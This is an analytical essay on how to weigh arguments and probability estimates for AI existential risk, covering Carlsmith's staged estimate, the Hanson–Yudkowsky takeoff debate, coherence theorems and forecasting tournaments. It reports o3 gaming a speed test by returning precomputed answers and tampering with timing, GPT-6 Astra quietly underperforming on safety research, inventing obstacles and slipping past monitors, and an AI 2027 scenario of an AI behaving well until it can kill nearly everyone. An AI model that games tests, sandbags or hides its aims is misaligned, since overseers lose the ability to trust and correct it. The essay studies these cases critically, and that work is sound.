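Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrates this well because it gives a probability for every stage of its argument. Carlsmith estimated each probability for the period up to 2070, assuming that the earlier stages had happened. The middle column of figures shows his estimates, and the other columns show the effect of lowering or raising the first five by ten percentage points.

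| Stage | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, of the order of $1 trillion | 55% | 65% | 75% |
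| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** |

Few people could say confidently whether 40% or 50% is the better figure for the third stage, yet small changes like this together move the answer nearly sevenfold. Some of an author's errors would cancel out if they were unrelated, but someone who is a little too gloomy about AI in general will probably be too gloomy at every stage. Open Philanthropy's reviewers made their own estimates for the same argument, and the results ranged from less than one in a million to more than 77%.

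So Pinker is right that uncertainty accumulates, but that doesn't mean the true figure is low. Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of each stage in this way gives too low a result, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles in August 2015 between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance of clearing each, or about a 2% chance overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of clearing the fourth should be better than even. If Silver had set the six chances at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the overall chance would have been about 14%.

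Yudkowsky adds two other sources of bias. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, so adding stages makes the product smaller. The list also leaves out other routes to the same result. Soares has similarly argued that AI disaster has many possible causes, while survival needs many things to go right. If survival took six steps with a 65% chance each, humanity's chance would be under 8%. This arithmetic is as sound as Carlsmith's, so the answer depends heavily on which outcome is assumed to need the long list of conditions.

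In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. A year later, in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he described how seeing capable language models had made the danger feel more real to him, even though he had expected them. He thought a good Bayesian shouldn't be moved this way. By the rules of probability, a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of one day putting the risk at 40% must therefore put it at 8% or more now.

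### One long argument or many weak ones

In *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky proposed a different remedy for fragile chains of reasoning. A sequence thinker builds one model of a question, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the resulting conclusion. A cluster thinker considers the question from several perspectives, works out which decision each one supports and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Karnofsky also limits how much any single perspective can affect the decision, however large the numbers it produces.

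Suppose someone puts the probability of a danger at 10%, then finds four independent warning signs, each twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 1 to 9 up to 16 to 9, or 64%. If one sign proves worthless, the probability falls to 47%. An argument with four steps, each 80% likely to be sound, has a 41% chance of being sound throughout, but if one step is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. However, warning signs are often less independent than they look. If all four came from the same essay and should count as one sign, the probability should have risen only to 18%.

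Karnofsky prefers clusters for making decisions. He thinks sequences are better for coming up with ideas and seeing where people disagree, and that they sometimes lead to an important conclusion that conventional wisdom would have blocked. He later came to see AI as one of the gravest dangers, so preferring many weak arguments doesn't have to favour the sceptics.

Other critics draw on David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience, so nobody could discover that fire burns just by examining the idea of fire. If Hume was right, the same is true of what a superintelligent machine would do, and experiments on existing systems are worth more than any amount of deduction. Hume also warned that when a person making plans in politics or business relies on a long chain of consequences, "something is sure to happen, that will disconcert his reasoning."

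In the same essay, though, Hume said that speculation on general subjects could hardly be too subtle, provided it was sound. A story about which company builds which machine in which year is the kind of chain he warned against. The claim that more power makes almost any goal easier to achieve is much more general, and people have plenty of experience of it from governments, companies and one another, but they lack experience of how far it applies to machines.

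Humility about long arguments doesn't justify confidence that AI is safe either. Carlsmith's rule applies to sceptics too. A sceptic who sees a 10% chance that future evidence will justify putting the risk at 5% can't consistently put it below 0.5% today.

### The 2008 debate about sudden takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson made one of the earliest detailed criticisms of Yudkowsky's reasoning in a debate on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and that one small project might therefore go from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where the reaction died away when each splitting atom caused slightly less than one more to split on average, but doubled every two minutes when that number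 reached 1.0006.

Hanson expected dramatic change. He estimated that human activity had doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of the same size would make the economy double every few weeks or months. But no group left everyone else behind in the earlier transitions, because innovations spread, and groups traded with and copied one another. He thought intelligence consisted of many useful tools and pieces of knowledge, so one team was unlikely to find a single trick that beat the combined work of the rest of the world.

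They also disagreed about what sort of argument to trust. Hanson wanted to use concepts that researchers had already tested on many cases, such as economists' accounts of growth and innovation. "Recursive self-improvement" was a new concept that Yudkowsky had devised for a case nobody had observed, so nobody knew how well it worked. Yudkowsky answered that the old data came from a world in which human brains had stayed the same, so an economist's curve fitted to that data might fail as soon as the brains doing the research could change.

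That is a fair reason to doubt the curve, but it does little to support Yudkowsky's own forecast, since a break in the pattern could go in many directions. Later events partly support each of them. AI came from large companies spending enormous sums, with several close together at the front, much as Hanson would have expected. But the leading systems also rest on one fairly simple method that works across many subjects, which fits poorly with Hanson's view of intelligence as a huge collection of separate tools. Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI can do the research itself, so a competitive race before that point doesn't refute it.

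### Must a capable agent maximise something?

Some parts of these arguments are mathematical, and people can check them before a superintelligence exists. One is the premise that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number to every outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total. The premise is important because a maximiser whose numbers are slightly wrong would have reason to resist correction and gather resources without limit.

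Yudkowsky and others supported the premise with what they called coherence theorems. They argued that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow strategies that leave it worse off by its own standards, and that a capable agent would stop doing that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It shows that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

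The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the cited theorems supports this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume their four conditions and don't prove that an agent who violates one will lose out. Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Imagine a traveller who can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Lisbon. Adding a $50 voucher to the Rome trip doesn't settle the choice, as it would if the traveller were exactly indifferent, but they do prefer Rome with the voucher to Rome without it. The usual argument against such a person is that they can lose money through swaps they don't object to. If they hold a ticket to Rome with the voucher, they have no objection to swapping it for Lisbon, and then Lisbon for Rome without the voucher,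 which leaves them $50 worse off.

Thornley answers that the traveller, who still can't rank the two cities, can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up Rome with the voucher, they refuse Rome without it and go to Lisbon.

John Wentworth and David Lorell responded that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing in advance to a way of filling them, so powerful agents may end up with complete preferences. But this is a prediction about what training or reflection would produce, and it needs its own evidence. If gaps can last, they might be useful. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they wouldn't sacrifice anything to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button.

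In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out another weakness in the premise, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility function ranks twitching highest at each moment. To conclude that a maximiser of expected utility will seek power, one has to assume that its utility is about the state of the world, such as the number of factories, and no theorem establishes this.

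Capable AI systems may still turn out to pursue large goals single-mindedly, because companies want systems that can finish long projects without giving up, and they train for it. This reason comes from business and engineering, and it can be stronger or weaker. The theorem does not show, as it seemed to, that every capable mind must pursue goals this way.

### What language models changed

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that brings about any outcome its owner describes. An owner whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her far away from the building. It does so by blowing up the gas main, which throws her body out. The owner could add that she must be alive, but would then need to rule out lifelong injury and other harms, until the wish contained most of what people care about.

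People at MIRI had argued for years that it would be hard to specify human values in a form that a machine could use. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that GPT-4's ability to understand requests counts against that argument. Anyone could now describe an outcome to a language model and get a sensible judgment of whether people would want it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human wishes, and that the difficulty was to make it care about them.

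Their earlier writing does support them on that point. But Barnett also made a narrower claim, which the reply does not refute. Machines came to understand human wishes while they were still weak, and developers can use these weak systems to judge the behaviour of others. If that understanding had come only once machines were too powerful to control, it would have been too late to help. This makes one part of the problem easier than the old essays suggested, but it does not show whether a model will act on what it understands.

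Some evidence since 2025 supports the pessimists on that question. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned that, and interfered with the timing. METR later asked it ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. It could evidently identify what the user wanted, but did something else that scored well. The finding that later versions of o3 follow their beliefs about the grader more closely also supports the pessimists.

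OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research to make models more capable, and about 10% when presented as safety research. Staff had already noticed the model dropping working solutions and inventing obstacles. Its output didn't mention that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, and Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning.

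A model that quietly does worse at safety research resembles the danger described in the old arguments, but the details fit less well. The drop in performance was associated with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. Nothing suggests that Astra was trying to gain power. Its developers also found and measured the problem while they could still retrain the model. Yudkowsky's critics can fairly cite that as a case of learning by trial and error, which he expects to fail with a more capable system.

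### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The most public version of the argument is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They say that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, so nobody chooses what the system ends up wanting. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people now drink sodas sweetened with sucralose, which has almost no calories. They argue that a trained AI could likewise end up with desires only loosely connected to what its trainers rewarded. Once it was far more capable than people, it would use the Earth's resources for its own ends, and everyone would die as a side effect, leaving developers no second attempt.

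Several reviewers who take the danger seriously thought the book claimed too much. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution, because AI developers can to some extent look ahead, inspect what they are building and change their methods when something goes wrong, none of which evolution could do. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, focused on the claim about a single attempt. That claim depends on a sudden leap in ability, which was the subject of the debate with Hanson, and she found that the book hardly argued for one. If AI improves more gradually, people can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that mistakes by a system too weak to take over may not reveal how a stronger one will behave, but this supports treating disaster as a serious possibility more than as a certainty.

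The book differs from Carlsmith's report in its confidence. A conclusion that depends on six steps can be 95% probable only if the steps average about 99% each. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that there are many separate ways to reach the same outcome, just as a novice will lose to a chess grandmaster even though nobody can predict the moves. The comparison works if the machine is both far more able than us and opposed to us, but the reviewers questioned those two steps.

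Other critics attacked the form of the argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the case for AI doom fits whatever happens. If models behave badly, that confirms it, and if they behave well, they may be pretending, or not yet capable enough for the problem to show. The three open by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They have an interest in the outcome, because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

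One reader answered that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only one type of evidence. That is a fair reply to anyone who ignores arguments altogether, but people making the argument still need to say what observations would count against its conclusion. Engineers can learn a bridge's strength by testing the steel, without loading the bridge until it collapses. Some parts of the case for AI catastrophe can be tested in a similar way. If models trained in many different ways kept the goals their developers intended, even when they had good reason to think nobody was watching, the claim that training produces alien desires would become much less probable. Yudkowsky and Soares would make a stronger case if they said how much less probable.

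The quality of the argument matters more because of what they ask governments to do. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected to their proposal that an international coalition destroy rogue data centres, if necessary by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. A modest probability of extinction might justify large sums for research or strict testing, but risking a nuclear war to prevent it requires a much stronger case.

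### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on whether AI might destroy humanity. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker answered at much greater length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

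Pinker and Alexander disagree first about what intelligence is. Pinker says that people who fear AI treat it as a quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that abilities tend to go together in animals and people, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

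Alexander then reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 both men took part in a long email argument about whether larger language models would overcome GPT-3's mistakes. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that such failures would continue. In 2023 he also doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

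Alexander clearly has the better argument about whether AI would keep improving, but Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. Thought alone is enough to prove a theorem but not to learn whether a drug is safe. A machine might need laboratories, time and some failures before it could do much of what the darker stories describe. That would slow it down and perhaps give people a chance to notice, but it wouldn't limit what the machine could eventually learn.

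Pinker also thinks that engineers would never build the machines in these stories. His favourite target is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paper clips because someone gave it that single goal. In a letter published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he wrote that nobody designs complex technology to do one thing regardless of the consequences, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. This is a good objection to the idea of a designer typing in a foolish goal, but it doesn't address the present worry that training produces goals nobody typed in. For example, o3 tampered with the timing of its tests, though OpenAI hadn't asked it to. The maker of a food processor also knows where the danger is and can put a guard there, whereas OpenAI's monitors mostly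 missed what GPT-6 Astra was doing.

Competition helps Pinker's case up to a point. A programming assistant that cheats is a bad product, so its makers have a strong reason to fix it. They have less evidence to work from if a fault appears only when a system is strong enough to benefit from it, as a scheming system's would.

In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) finds that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Robbins also identifies a disagreement that has little to do with the nature of intelligence. AI runs on chips people make and electricity people generate, which Pinker regards as insurance against an apocalypse, but Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves.

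*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, shows what he has in mind. A superintelligent AI behaves well for years, curing most diseases and ending poverty. It waits until it has covered prairies and icecaps with its own factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. An AI that needs people has a reason to wait, so Pinker's insurance lasts as long as people run the power stations and chip factories. Whether they would hand that work over to an AI that had served them well for years depends on what companies, armies and voters want, and knowing a lot about AI doesn't make anyone an expert on that.

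## Putting a number on AI catastrophe

People who have weighed such arguments often sum up their view as a probability that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it, often called p(doom). Carlsmith's first estimate was about 5%, and Alexander has put the chance of extinction at 33%. Such numbers now come up in policy debates. A 10% chance over a few decades would make AI a higher priority than almost anything else a government works on.

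Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these figures. They don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability, only to basing policy on a figure that nobody can justify to a doubter. They think an official who stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download should be able to explain why to the people who lose out.

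A forecaster can persuade a doubter of a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do with drivers, or by deducing it from a theory they both accept. Scientists combine the two methods for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, know how impacts become rarer as size increases, and can estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no past cases of superintelligent machines to count. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power such a machine would need, but these estimates depend on shaky assumptions and don't address whether people would lose control.

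That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which a doubter has reason to trust only if the forecaster has done well on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster could have such a track record on extinction, and that the published estimates are probably too high.

### What to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster counts to make an estimate. An insurer can compare a driver with others of the same age or with others in the same city, and the two estimates may differ by 20%. With AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on which reference class the forecaster chooses.

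Suppose someone treats AI as one more powerful technology and lists 98 earlier ones, none of which wiped out humanity. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives a chance of (0 + 1) / (98 + 2), or 1%, that the next technology will cause human extinction. This rule is the formula for the imagined coconut throws with β set to 1. Someone who instead treats AI as the arrival of a more capable species might put the chance above 50%, because most large mammals in the Americas and Australia died out after people arrived.

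Both comparisons are strained, because earlier technologies didn't make plans and mammoths didn't design the people who hunted them. The list of technologies is also flawed because nobody would be left to make it if one of them had killed everyone, so it would show no human extinctions however dangerous technology is.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, defends using reference classes even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, when Greece seemed about to, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work in geopolitics. They say the comparisons people offer for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control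 of it. That seems too strong, since the history of engineering is some evidence of how often people keep control of complicated new systems, though it can't settle whether 1% or 50% is more accurate.

People sometimes try to end this dispute by appealing to "the outside view", meaning a forecast from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in 2021 that people had come to use the phrase for many different methods, including counting past cases, extending a trend, averaging several estimates, deferring to experts, correcting for their own biases and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Tetlock's research supports some of these methods for some questions, and Kokotajlo thought the others gained undeserved prestige from sharing the name. He advised people to drop the phrase and name the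 method they were using. The methods can also conflict. Distrust of science fiction lowers an estimate of AI risk, while deferring to worried AI researchers raises it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such estimates ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, recruited 169 people. About half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions were about geopolitics and resolved within a year or two.

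Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next, the organisers put experts and superforecasters together in mixed teams, and finally each team looked at other teams' forecasts. The recruitment notice promised participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how active and accurate they were.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes what the organisers rewarded instead. They wanted explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. They also paid bonuses for correctly predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. If two careful panels can't communicate, each panel's best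 guess at the other's answer may be its own honest answer. In an earlier experiment on questions whose answers became known, reciprocal scoring had produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

This tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, gave the main results in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

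| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The agreement on natural causes supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about records and theories. Both groups could look up how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and they gave nearly the same answer. On AI, the two groups' answers differed by a factor of eight, and answers within the same group differed even more. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

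Superforecasters' doubts about technical progress explain only part of the gap. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match people across the board by 2070, their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to only 1%.

Few participants changed their minds in four months, although they could earn money by changing other people's. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing weak evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

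The discussions may not have given participants much chance to weigh each other's arguments, though. Participants had up to 59 questions to consider. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements.

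### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute tried something close to this the following spring. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

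Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think if it did or didn't happen. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, learning whether this happened would on average shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics would become about ten times as worried if it did,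 but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

The two sides agreed more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

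The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought that more intelligent species tend to displace less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Evidence about AI in the next few years can shift these starting points only a little. For a bigger shift, the participants would have to agree on what evidence to expect if each starting point were right.

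### Why the estimates are so far apart

titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts disagreed even more widely. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction in the next five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, points out that a guess about an ordinary quantity has natural limits. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than 10,000 and less than a billion. A probability of extinction can be a millionth or a billionth, and nothing familiar tells a person that the guess has gone too far.

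Even plenty of data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, and the chance that an attack kills at least x people is roughly proportional to x^(−a) for some number a. titotal extended this pattern until x was the whole population of the world, and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would kill everyone in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span only about three powers of ten, and the pattern has to hold for another seven. The researchers' estimates of a also varied between periods, from 1.5 to 3. Over seven powers of ten, changing a by 1.5 changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

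The form of a question can matter nearly as much. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be wildly wrong. An employee of the institute expected the form of the question to affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but the organisers hadn't tested this in the tournament.

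Wording also affects AI researchers' estimates. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A different set of respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one way for the first to happen. This is the same error as in the Linda problem, though a preference for round numbers like 5% and 10% may exaggerate the gap.

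Modesty can also lead people to overestimate a risk, because they treat their own ignorance as a reason to think it more likely. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to guess the chance of a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's guess is too high by a factor of 700.

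### Whether scores can expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters disagree this much about rare events, trusting the ones with the best records can't solve the problem. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event. A second forecaster, G, is just as good but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, how many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score?

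The answer depends on the scoring rule, the formula that grades forecasts against outcomes. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor say that F and G would need around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

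One can check this by calculating F's advantage. Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below ε. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about

ε²/4 = 0.000025 with the logarithmic score

ε³/3 = 0.00000033 with the Brier score

Luck makes scores vary far more than this. The standard deviation from one question to the next, σ, is 0.5 for the logarithmic score and about 0.2 for the Brier score. If F and G each answer N questions, and none of F's questions are the same as G's, the number they need is

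N = 2 × (1.645 × σ / advantage)²

This comes to about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote explains that N grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. They get their figures of a hundred million and a trillion by setting ε to 0.01 and leaving out the constants. So they are right on their own assumptions, though they understate the difficulty for the logarithmic score.

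But their calculation gives the forecasters different questions, so F may lose because it got a harder set. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then make identical forecasts and get identical scores on 99% of them, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. Their scores differ only on the rare events, and the standard deviation of that difference is much smaller, about 0.005 for the logarithmic score and 0.00006 for the Brier score. The factor of 2 also drops out of the formula.

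| Scoring rule | Forecasts needed, different questions | Forecasts needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

Even 100,000 questions are more than necessary, because only about 1,000 of them are about events with a probability below 1%. An organiser could ask only about such events, for example whether a stable government will fall next month. G would say 1% every time, which implies that about ten events in 1,000 would happen, but only about five would.

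Larger overestimates take fewer questions to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 questions are enough to raise strong doubts. Telling one in 10,000 from one in a million this way would take about 30,000 questions, more than most tournaments could manage.

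An exaggerator can therefore be detected, so that part of the argument fails. The problem of comparison remains. A forecaster who predicts coups and bank failures very well hasn't shown any skill at predicting what a superintelligent machine would do. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody would start to expect aliens because a good election forecaster predicted their arrival.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't help much either in deciding whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction. Survival is only 1.03 times as probable under the lower figure, so seeing it would move someone who had been evenly divided between the estimates to just 50.7% confidence in the lower one. Results on nearer-term questions haven't settled the matter so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found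 that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates exaggerate the risk. People often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and those who join the AI safety community constantly hear that it is dangerous. This could have affected the tournament's forecasts, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

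Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that scoring rules may add to the bias isn't quite right. Someone who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will report the high end. But suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001%, depending on which theory of AI is correct. Both scoring rules reward them for reporting the average, about 5%, which is also the correct credence by the ordinary rules of probability. The rules therefore aren't making them exaggerate. The example does show how one frightening theory can account for nearly all of a person's estimate, even if they only half believe it.

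There are also reasons to suspect errors in the other direction. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and the sceptics in the follow-up study started from that assumption. The tournament also ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from AI rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. But when the institute went back to a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, most hadn't changed their minds.

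Narayanan and Kapoor know that forecasters might be too optimistic but set the possibility aside. They think people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high risk estimate have to defend that estimate, including against the charge of bias. That is a reasonable principle for politics, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

### Using a number that nobody can check

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and then moved to Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024. She argued that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words obscure how likely they think something is. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to terms such as "probably", their answers varied widely. Numbers also let people see who keeps being surprised by the progress of AI.

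In one of Hickman's examples, a person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The person also gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall estimate. Hickman didn't intend the mistake, but it supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead of giving numbers.

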